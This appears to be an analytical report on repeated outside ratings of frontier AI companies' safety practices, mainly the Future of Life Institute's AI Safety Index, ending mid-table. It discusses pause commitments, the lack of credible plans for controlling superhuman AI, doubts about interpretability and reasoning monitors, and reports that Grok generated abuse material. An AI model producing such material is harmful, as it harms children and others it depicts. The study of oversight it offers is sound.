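# What repeated outside ratings show about change in AI companies' safety practices since 2023

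## What is being rated and what deepening would mean

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. Since 2023, most of them have made public promises about how they will keep those models from causing serious harm, and several outside groups have begun to grade the promises and how the companies act on them. The graders are non-profit organisations, university researchers and, in one case, a single analyst. Some have published more than one round of grades. These repeated rounds are the best available evidence on whether voluntary safety commitments have become more demanding, stayed the same or weakened. They are hard to interpret, however, because the graders changed their methods while the companies were changing their practices.

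### The companies and their promises

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The companies that qualify change over time, and each rater sets its own criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, rates nine companies in the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American or American-owned; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese; and Mistral is French.

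Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint promises in July 2023, when they agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have outside experts and their own staff red-team their models, meaning deliberately try to draw out dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. Finally, they agreed to work toward sharing information about risks, prioritise research on societal harms, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate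 change.

Some of these commitments are more definite than others. It is easy to tell whether a company has published a report on a new model, but almost any activity could count as working toward information sharing. Commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. The text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. No clause requires a company to withhold a model, whatever the tests find.

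Eight more companies signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined later, bringing the total to sixteen. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assesses how far all sixteen kept their commitments. Several of them, such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, are not frontier developers by any usual definition, so an average over all signatories is a poor guide to how frontier developers did.

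In May 2024 sixteen companies, nine of them White House signatories, made further promises at a summit in Seoul. The newcomers included xAI, Mistral, Zhipu and the South Korean firms Naver and Samsung. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeat the White House list almost item for item, as existing best practice. They also add a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

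A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under the Seoul text, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, monitors how close its models come, and describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below them. Under the strongest clause, a pause commitment, the company will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below the threshold. The White House text contains nothing similar. The written promises therefore became more demanding between July 2023 and May 2024.

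The policies that companies wrote in response vary a good deal. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, has catalogued them without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve published frameworks and identifies nine recurring elements. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the policy. Nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. A threshold means little without such testing, because a weaker test can make a dangerous model look safe.

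### Why keeping a promise may prove little

Political scientists encountered this problem earlier, with treaties. By the 1990s, a group of scholars had found that states generally keep their international agreements even where nobody punishes violations. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that lapses come mostly from vague wording, limited capacity and changed circumstances. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign. If states mostly sign treaties that demand little, they will mostly comply, but that doesn't show whether they would comply with a demanding one.

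Their illustration is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make similarly few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has not looked at the programme. An orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes by playing easier pieces, and counting wrong notes won't reveal that change.

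Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it requires a party to depart from what it would have done without the agreement. Compliance is only whether the party does what it agreed to, however little that was. Depth is hard to measure because no one can observe what the party would have done otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the situation at the time of signing or a projection of the trend up to then, and admit that both methods are crude. Even crude estimates can show that an agreement is shallow. The interim agreement from the first round of strategic arms talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly the number that the two sides already had or were building. The second round's treaty left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both sides could comply with either agreement while carrying on much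 as planned.

A simple model shows why shallow agreements are so common. Suppose two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to cut it. The deeper the cut, the more each gains if both keep to it, but the gain from cheating grows faster. In this example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, while even the threat of endless retaliation can sustain at most a cut of about 37 percent. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger enforcement, unless something else, such as new technology, price changes or new ideas, makes cheating less attractive.

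The argument carries over from states to AI companies with some adjustment, since safety practice has no natural unit like a tariff rate. The selection problem is, if anything, worse for companies, because states have to bargain over a treaty with other states. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI companies design their own commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and then interpret the results.

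Depth can differ within one promise, as in the White House commitment to internal and outside testing of AI systems. In KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, a news report from July 2023, officials acknowledged that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised, and most already ran internal red-teaming. For those companies, the promise of internal testing had almost no depth, while the promise of outside testing had more because the companies had never all agreed to it before.

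The Seoul promise to publish a framework is an even clearer case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one before the summit, so they could meet the publication requirement without doing anything new. The other companies had to produce one, but the text let each company set its own thresholds and decide what would follow from crossing them. Anthropic's framework, in the version METR examined, called for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cohere's dealt with matters such as malware and insecure code, and METR does not list it under capability thresholds or conditions for halting. xAI's described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Simply counting published frameworks would give all three companies the same mark.

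Legislation has begun to change enforcement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. By the logic of the treaty argument, such fines could help hold a company to a demanding promise, but where the company writes the promise itself, they also give it a reason to write an undemanding one.

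### Four things a rating can measure

Ratings of "safety practices" differ in what they look at, and a company can improve on one count while it slips on another.

A rater can score what a company writes. The purest example is the work of Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, who scored the text of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This method is the closest thing to a direct measure of depth because it assesses what the company has committed to do. But as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

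A rater can score what a company discloses, for instance about its training data, test results or the instructions it gives its models. Disclosure is relatively easy to check from outside. But a company can disclose poor practices or keep good ones secret, and a fall in disclosure does not by itself show that the company has stopped doing the work it no longer reports.

Most readers probably expect a safety rating to cover conduct, meaning whether the company ran the tests, gave outsiders access, and held back a model when its own rules required it. Conduct is the hardest of the four to observe. Raters depend on what companies publish, how they answer questionnaires, and what leaks out, so conduct scores often partly measure how much a company discloses.

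Finally, a rater can test how the models behave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a recent example that compares leading models as they act as autonomous agents. Such tests don't rely on company documents, but they leave out most of the commitments, because good behaviour in a test cannot show whether the company would pause development if a later model proved dangerous.

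The AI Safety Index combines all four. It collects evidence on 37 indicators, including framework content, published model specifications, tests that companies have carried out, and models' results on safety benchmarks. Three of the indicators cover whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. A panel of experts gives one grade to each domain, or group of indicators, so a company's grade could stay the same if it published a better whistleblowing policy but treated whistleblowers worse.

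### What each kind of change would look like

Deepening means that commitments require more over time and that companies do more under them. If it has happened, scores for written commitments should rise on the items that bind a company, such as measurable thresholds, outside audits and pause commitments. Scores for conduct should also rise, perhaps after a delay, and the leading companies' scores should rise as well as the laggards'. If the average rises only because latecomers have published their first frameworks, existing practice has spread to more companies, which has some value, but the most demanding commitments have not become stricter.

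Stagnation would appear as flat scores on those binding items, even if the overall average changed. Unchanged practices may also become less adequate, because a company that applied the same tests and safeguards in 2026 as in 2024 would be applying them to far more capable models. A rubric that does not account for this would record no change.

Weakening would lower scores on the same items, even if documents grew longer and more numerous. Compliance scores might well rise at the same time, because easier promises are easier to keep. Conversely, a company that makes a hard commitment may miss part of it and score worse on compliance than a rival that promised almost nothing. Compliance scores are therefore ambiguous until someone checks what the promises required in each year.

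All of this assumes comparability, meaning that equal scores in two editions reflect equal practice. That assumption easily fails. If a rater adds a company that scores poorly, the average falls even though no company has changed. New indicators, new graders or a stricter standard can also change a grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had 35 indicators, and the summer 2026 edition added two on current harms. The usual remedy is a constant-item comparison, which uses only the indicators and companies present in both editions. This removes the effect of additions, but not the effect of graders changing their standards.

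### The ratings and their dates

Four series of ratings have enough history to compare over time. The AI Safety Index began in December 2024 with six companies, listed in *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024). The second edition, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), appeared in July 2025. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the third edition, which included eight companies.

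SaferAI started slightly earlier. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, and an article copied on the Longterm Wiki covers its second round alongside the second AI Safety Index. What is rated has also changed. SaferAI's account of the first system, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, describes grades out of five for how well developers implement risk management, whereas the December 2025 study gives percentages for the text of frameworks.

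AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by one analyst, Zach Stein-Perlman, who revised it in place instead of issuing separate reports. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by Stanford University researchers, measures how much developers disclose about their models.

| Rating | Editions | Companies | What the rater scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 | 10, 14, 13 | Disclosure |
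| AI Lab Watch | From April 2024, revised in place | Leading developers, mostly American | Safety practices in general, including frameworks |
| SaferAI ratings | October 2024, July 2025, December 2025 | OpenAI, Meta, xAI and others at first; 12 in December 2025 | Risk management at first; by December 2025 the text of safety frameworks |
| AI Safety Index | December 2024, July 2025, December 2025, July 2026 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | Written policy, disclosure, conduct and model behaviour |

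Only the transparency index has a 2023 edition. The other three began after the White House commitments and the first safety frameworks, so they cannot show whether companies changed their practices when they made those promises. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index also began after the Seoul summit. Adopting a first framework was perhaps the largest single step any of these companies took, but this mostly happened before these ratings began or right around their start.

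One-off studies fill a little of the gap. In October 2023 the British government published 42 recommended practices, and six leading companies released their safety policies the same day. *AI Safety Policies*, a quick review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with the recommendations. It shows some of what companies were willing to write down in 2023, but its criteria differ from those of all the later series. Only the transparency index allows a like-for-like comparison going back to 2023, and it measures disclosure.

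## Expert-panel grades in four editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the broadest of the four series. Between December 2024 and July 2026, outside experts graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai four times. The scores of the three leading companies rose until late 2025 and then levelled off. The experts' written comments are often more informative than their grades, and those in the latest edition are much gloomier.

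### How the institute arrives at a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute choose the companies and the indicators, then gather evidence from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also send each company a questionnaire. They sort the evidence into grading sheets, with an entry for each company on each indicator. In the July 2025 sheets, for example, they recorded that Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations of whether its model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Meta had mentioned such tests without publishing results, and DeepSeek had reported none.

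The sheets cover six domains, whose contents have changed somewhat between editions. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company ran on its current models, Current Harms mostly covers how those models behave, and Safety Frameworks covers the company's published policy. Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability includes company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing includes disclosure and public statements about risk.

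A panel of six to eight outside academics and non-profit leaders then reads the sheets. Members grade every company from A+ to F in the domains closest to their expertise. Each letter corresponds to a number on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A- down to 0 for an F.

Panellists are supposed to judge companies against a fixed standard, not against each other. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), includes a short grading scale for each domain. An A for Risk Assessment required a detailed understanding of every risk the company's systems pose, with outside verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations. A D meant the company's assessments were too thin to show how large the risks were, and an F meant it had not seriously engaged with the subject.

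No formula converts the indicators into a letter grade, so two panellists can grade the same indicators differently because they have different priorities. In July 2025, one panellist put most weight on how a framework treats risks and who is in charge, reasoning that a good understanding of risk achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it.

The institute averages the panellists' numbers within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. Anthropic's scores from December 2025, in the order of the domains above, show the arithmetic:

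(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) / 6 = 2.67

The published letter grades seem to be rounded down, so a score of 2.67 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. This can make a trivial change look meaningful. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, though the text of that edition still gives it a C+ in one place. In December 2025, at least three panellists had to grade a domain for it to receive a score. If only three did, a drop of that size could result from two of them marking OpenAI one step lower in a single domain. The numbers are a better guide than the letters, but differences of a few hundredths are not worth interpreting. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the panellists disagreed.

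### The overall scores

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
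| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Anthropic has had the highest score in every edition, but nearly all of its improvement came between the first and the second. OpenAI improved the most, gaining almost a full grade point by December 2025, and had overtaken Google DeepMind by then. In July 2026, the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fell by 0.01 to 0.07. Meta's score has risen in every edition, but its grade is still D+. xAI's score rose in 2025 and then lost all of that gain.

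Much of the leaders' early rise came from one domain, which the institute called Transparency and Communication in 2024 and Information Sharing from 2025. Anthropic's score there rose from 1.63 to 3.70, OpenAI's from 0.88 to 3.00 and Google DeepMind's from 1.13 to 3.00. If those scores had not changed, Anthropic's overall score would have risen by 0.17 instead of 0.51, and Google DeepMind's would have fallen by 0.10. The institute also changed what the domain covered, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the companies became that much more open. Scores for Risk Assessment, which is closer to conduct, changed little. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's fell slightly, and OpenAI's rose by 0.10.

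The next edition, in December 2025, shows nearly the reverse. Risk Assessment scores rose by 0.68 for Anthropic, 0.80 for OpenAI and 0.88 for Google DeepMind. According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel praised all three for well-designed internal experiments and for their efforts to bring out what their models could do. In July 2025, the panel had commended Anthropic as the only company to run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, which measures whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help. In the December edition, no company had run one, but Anthropic's Risk Assessment score still rose.

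Falling scores for Current Harms offset part of that gain. OpenAI's score dropped from 3.00 to 1.77, though the later edition used different benchmarks. The institute urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and to act less adversarially toward alleged victims. Anthropic lost marks because it began training on users' conversations by default in August 2025. It had previously been the only company in the index that didn't do so.

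Anthropic's score was flat in July 2026, but its letter grade rose in four domains and fell in two, Risk Assessment and Information Sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in Risk Assessment. The panel complained again that no company had run uplift trials on the models under review and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of its models. It acknowledged that its own staff had used the models broadly for a period before the outside tests ended.

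### Better frameworks, weaker promises

Two domains bear most directly on whether commitments have deepened. Each cell in the table lists the grades from the four editions in order.

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+, C, C+, B- | D+, D, D, D+ |
| OpenAI | D-, C, C+, C+ | D-, F, D, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D-, D+, C+, C | D, D-, D, D |
| Meta | F, D+, D+, C- | F, F, F, F |
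| xAI | F, D+, D+, D | F, F, F, F |
| Z.ai | F, F, D-, D- | F, F, F, F |

Grades for Safety Frameworks show the clearest upward trend in the index. In December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework, although all six companies then in the index had promised one at the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI moved from F to D+ by July 2025, largely because they had released frameworks by then, though xAI's was still a draft. Zhipu had not published its promised framework, and received another F.

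The leaders raised their scores by improving their existing frameworks. Google DeepMind's score rose from 1.50 to 2.45 in the second half of 2025, after it added harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) to the risks it covers. It also introduced tests meant to detect a dangerous capability before a model fully has it. The panel praised Meta's framework for defining thresholds by outcomes, but thought the point at which Meta would have to act was too high. xAI adopted some numerical thresholds but did not explain what would happen if a model crossed one.

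In the July 2026 edition, however, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pause commitments. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One panellist wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The panel found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

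Anthropic nevertheless received its best grade yet for Safety Frameworks in the same edition, a B-. The panel considered its framework the most detailed, with clear definitions and risk tiers, a named officer responsible for the policy, and provisions for outsiders to check the company's compliance and review its risk reports. A panellist could reasonably value these features and still deplore the change on pausing. The grade can rise even when a company weakens the most demanding promise in its framework, because none of the domain's four broad indicators (identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governance) is devoted to pausing, which had its own indicator in 2024.

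The pause commitments were never very firm. In December 2024 the panel found that no framework was specific enough about when a company would pause. In July 2025 it added that no company had set concrete triggers that outsiders could verify, or a reliable way to enforce them. The companies then moved from vague promises to conditional ones. This is still a loss by the standard of depth, because a promise that lapses when a competitor ignores it requires little of a company in a race, when it would matter most.

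By contrast, external review, another binding item, seems to have become stronger, at least on paper, as Anthropic's framework now includes commitments to third-party audits. But under Risk Assessment, which covers what companies have done, a panellist noted that Anthropic had no independent audit, so it is too early to count the new commitments as a change in conduct.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has served on all four panels, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies had backed away from releasing new systems only when safety measures matched the systems' capabilities. He said they now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The panel as a whole used more restrained language, but it also warned of a race to the bottom in which each company can relax its rules because others have.

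Companies have also changed their positions outside the frameworks. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use. The panel still criticized it for its military work, including a reported link to an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The first edition had an indicator on military applications, the two 2025 editions did not, and the July 2026 edition has one again. Because the panel grades whole domains, the index has no separate grades for military use to compare over time.

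### Existential Safety: no grade above D+

No company has scored higher than D+ for Existential Safety. (A passage in the July 2026 edition gives the highest grade as C-, but the best grade in its table is D+.) Anthropic received a D+ in December 2024, dropped to D for two editions, and returned to D+ in July 2026. Meta, xAI and Z.ai have received an F in every edition.

The panel has made much the same complaint throughout, that companies say they are building AI that will match or surpass people but have not shown a credible plan for keeping it under control. In July 2025 one panellist said companies should show that the risks are below an acceptable level, and found that none had a plan for doing so. Another said no company had a coherent plan for what should happen if its own predictions came true. The highest-graded companies outscore the rest mainly because they publish more safety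 research and support outside researchers.

OpenAI's grades changed the most. Its grade fell to an F in July 2025, after the company lost most of its researchers in this area and failed to meet its commitments for the Superalignment project, which aimed to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. The grade then rose to a D and, in July 2026, to a D+. The institute listed OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow AI development as one of the company's constructive steps. The panel still found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three leading companies.

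Some panellists doubt that the companies' main lines of research could ever be enough. In 2026, one argued against relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention" and because studying the model alone leaves out the setting in which people use it. Another was sceptical of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A company could do much more of this work without earning much credit from either of them. Companies may therefore have done new work even though their grades stayed flat. The grades reflect the panel's view that such work falls far short of what the companies' own goals would require.

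In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that each could verify. None of the companies offered to go first. David Krueger, a panellist from the University of Montreal, welcomed the gestures but called the lack of progress toward credible safety plans scandalous.

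### Moves further down the table

xAI's rise in July 2025 owed most to Governance and Accountability, where it went from 0.57 to 1.85, and to its draft framework. The panel noted that xAI was registered as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had supported SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Neither tells us much about how xAI tested its models, and its score for Risk Assessment was still zero. It published more about its tests later that year, and the score rose to 1.18.

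By July 2026, xAI's overall grade was failing again. Panellists cited reports that its model Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to create nude images of others, including minors. They also found that the company had no clear decision-making authority for safety and no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's governance grade fell from D to F, but this may partly reflect reduced disclosure, since the company had described its whistleblowing arrangements in its previous questionnaire and did not return one this time.

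Meta overtook xAI with gradual gains. It ran more internal and external tests, gave more detail on how its models might cause harm, and, after a change of leadership, took extreme risks more seriously in public. Other parts of its record got worse or stayed poor. Its grade for Current Harms fell from D+ to D-, and one panellist cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The panel thought reasonably well of Meta's written whistleblowing policy but found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company.

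DeepSeek's scores are the least credible record of practice. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in about five months, then fell to 0.47. Its Risk Assessment score rose from 0 to 1.00 in December 2025, although the institute was still advising the company to introduce basic model evaluations. Some things had changed, as DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about risk and the company had helped write standards. But the institute had also begun giving panellists a summary of Chinese regulation with each domain, which may have changed how they interpreted the limited evidence on DeepSeek.

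Z.ai followed a similar path. In December 2025 it was the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, but seven months later the panel gave it an F for Risk Assessment and criticised it for leaving existential safety entirely to the government. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by about 0.1 despite better-than-expected benchmark results. Mistral entered the index in last place. It had no safety framework, and the panel thought its leaders consistently played down the risks.

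### The limits the institute acknowledges

The institute acknowledges several weaknesses in the index. The most important, which all ratings of conduct share, is that poor practices are hard to tell from poor disclosure. The staff cannot verify what companies report and have to assume that official statements are true. They cannot assess some practices at all, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft. Safety culture might matter more than any document, but it is hard to measure with indicators that rely on documents.

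The panel's freedom to choose its own weights also makes grades harder to compare across editions. The institute wants experts to use their judgement and accepts that this makes full consistency impossible. That is tolerable in a single edition, but a panellist who comes to care more about audits than about threat models will change a company's grade between editions even if the company has done nothing.

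In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute also acknowledged that its method was Western-centric. Companies get credit for self-regulation and voluntary disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and Chinese companies have less reason to regulate themselves because the state already regulates them. Later that year the institute added regulatory summaries meant to correct for this. They may have made the grades fairer but less comparable with the earlier ones.

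Current Harms has a narrower problem in its use of benchmarks, which panellists have repeatedly warned are a poor guide to what happens when millions of people use a model. The institute now describes benchmark performance as a floor and expects the domain to understate harms such as self-harm and the erosion of users' independent thinking.

### An advocacy group that grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI safety as well as grading companies on it. Its homepage lists the index among its recent projects, beside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and a campaign called "Protect What's Human". The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the July 2026 results by saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' news report on that edition, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action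 on catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its concerns.

The conflict is plain in one indicator in the Information Sharing domain, which since December 2025 has recorded whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The institute itself issued that statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company can have good safety practices and disagree with a ban, so endorsement measures agreement with the institute as much as it measures safety. Another indicator in the same domain records whether the company completed the institute's questionnaire.

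The effect on the scores is probably small. If panellists gave all ten indicators in the domain equal weight, going from an F to an A+ on the statement would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07. Panellists can also give the statement more weight, or none.

The institute's main safeguard is that panellists rather than its staff assign the grades. It says it chooses them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and publishes the evidence they saw. This protects the grades from direct interference, but the institute still chooses the questions and the graders. Tegmark himself invited the first panel. Panellists can ignore an indicator, but they cannot make Existential Safety count for less than a sixth of the total. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover this domain, and includes it because it considers the matter urgent.

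That choice lowers every company's score but does not create the trend. Without Existential Safety, Anthropic's scores in the first three editions would have been 2.24, 2.97 and 2.96, which are higher but show the same rise and plateau. Someone who thinks the institute exaggerates the danger has good reason to discount a C+ as a verdict on Anthropic, but less reason to dismiss the changes between editions, unless the panel's outlook also changed.

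Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies with its business model, which publish their model weights and leave customers to decide which safety controls to add. The panel has criticised Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek for releasing weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. It has also given them some credit, because people who run a model on their own computers can keep their data private. But openness doesn't fully explain Mistral's score of 0.33. Meta scored 1.06 in July 2025 even though the panel was criticising it for the same practice, and a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework.

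## How much of the movement in the index comes from changed methods

The largest changes in the AI Safety Index came between its first and second editions, when the Future of Life Institute also changed its method the most. Later editions are easier to compare. In the domains where the indicators stayed the same, the three leading companies' scores rose in the second half of 2025 and fell slightly in the first half of 2026, but some of the 2025 rise may reflect more generous grading.

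### What changed between editions

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Panellists | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

More changed after the first edition than the totals show. Going by names and definitions, only about 16 of the 42 indicators from 2024 have a recognisable successor in July 2025. The institute replaced the eight indicators under Safety Frameworks with four broad headings from SaferAI. It also cut Governance and Accountability from ten indicators to five, and built Information Sharing almost from scratch. The dropped indicators included carbon offsets, boards of directors, and compliance with public commitments, the last of which bears directly on whether voluntary promises work.

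Later changes were smaller. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute replaced two one-off robustness tests, which it could not repeat on newer models, with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. It also added three indicators on whether companies had joined particular commitments and statements. The institute says it kept 32 of 34 earlier indicators, but the July 2025 edition lists only 33. The correct number must be 33, since removing two and adding four gives the December total of 35. In July 2026 the institute kept all 35 and added two under Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use.

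Only Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell and David Krueger have served on all four panels. Two of the original seven panellists did not take part in July 2025, and one new member joined. All six members of that panel returned in December, along with two newcomers. Two people left and one joined before the 2026 edition.

The panel's background reading also changed. Since December 2025 the grading sheets have listed, beside each domain, the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The 2026 sheets added state laws from California, New York and Illinois. The institute told panellists not to use this material as a marking scheme, but the material probably influenced some of them. In December 2025 panellists criticised companies for falling short of the Code's standards on independent oversight, which could lower a company's grade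 even if its practice had not changed.

Adding companies to the index mainly affects its averages. The mean score of all companies was 1.25 in the first edition, then 1.40, 1.56 and 1.27. For the six companies included in every edition, the means were 1.25, 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63. Most of the overall mean's apparent return to its starting level comes from adding DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

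### Lobbying in three different domains

In December 2024, lobbying was one of five indicators under Transparency and Communication. The panel criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against safety rules such as California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, and praised xAI for supporting SB 1047. In July 2025 the institute moved lobbying to Governance and Accountability, where panellists gave it considerable weight. In December 2025 the institute moved it again, to Information Sharing, where it is one of ten indicators.

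When the lobbying indicator is moved out of a domain, companies that oppose regulation should gain there and companies that support it should lose. Governance scores in December 2025, after the indicator moved from that domain to Information Sharing, fit this pattern closely. Anthropic's score fell by 0.88 and xAI's by 0.65, while OpenAI's rose by 0.84, Google DeepMind's by 0.80 and Meta's by 0.43. Google DeepMind's Information Sharing score fell by 0.72, which nearly cancelled its gain in Governance.

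The move was one of several causes. OpenAI had completed its restructuring, and one panellist thought the outcome far better than expected because the non-profit kept significant control. Google DeepMind had given the institute details of its whistleblowing policy. But Anthropic had also disclosed more about its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish it, so the move is the most likely reason for most of its fall. Anthropic's governance probably did not deteriorate sharply in those five months, even though the Governance column alone suggests that it did.

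Moving an indicator between domains can also change its effect on the overall score. If panellists weighted every indicator in a domain equally, lobbying made up a thirtieth of the overall score in the first two editions and a sixtieth afterwards. The institute sets no weights, so the true figures depend on each panellist, but lobbying hard against regulation may have lowered a company's score by less from December 2025.

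### Where the first rise came from

Because the overall score is a plain average of six domains, it is easy to see which domains account for a change. Anthropic's overall score rose by 0.51 between December 2024 and July 2025. With the domains in the order of the table below, the calculation is:

(−0.17 − 0.03 + 0.48 − 0.57 + 1.28 + 2.07) / 6 = 0.51

| Change, December 2024 to July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
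|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | −0.17 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Current Harms | −0.03 | +1.32 | 0.00 |
| Safety Frameworks | +0.48 | +1.10 | +0.70 |
| Existential Safety | −0.57 | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Governance and Accountability | +1.28 | +0.27 | −0.68 |
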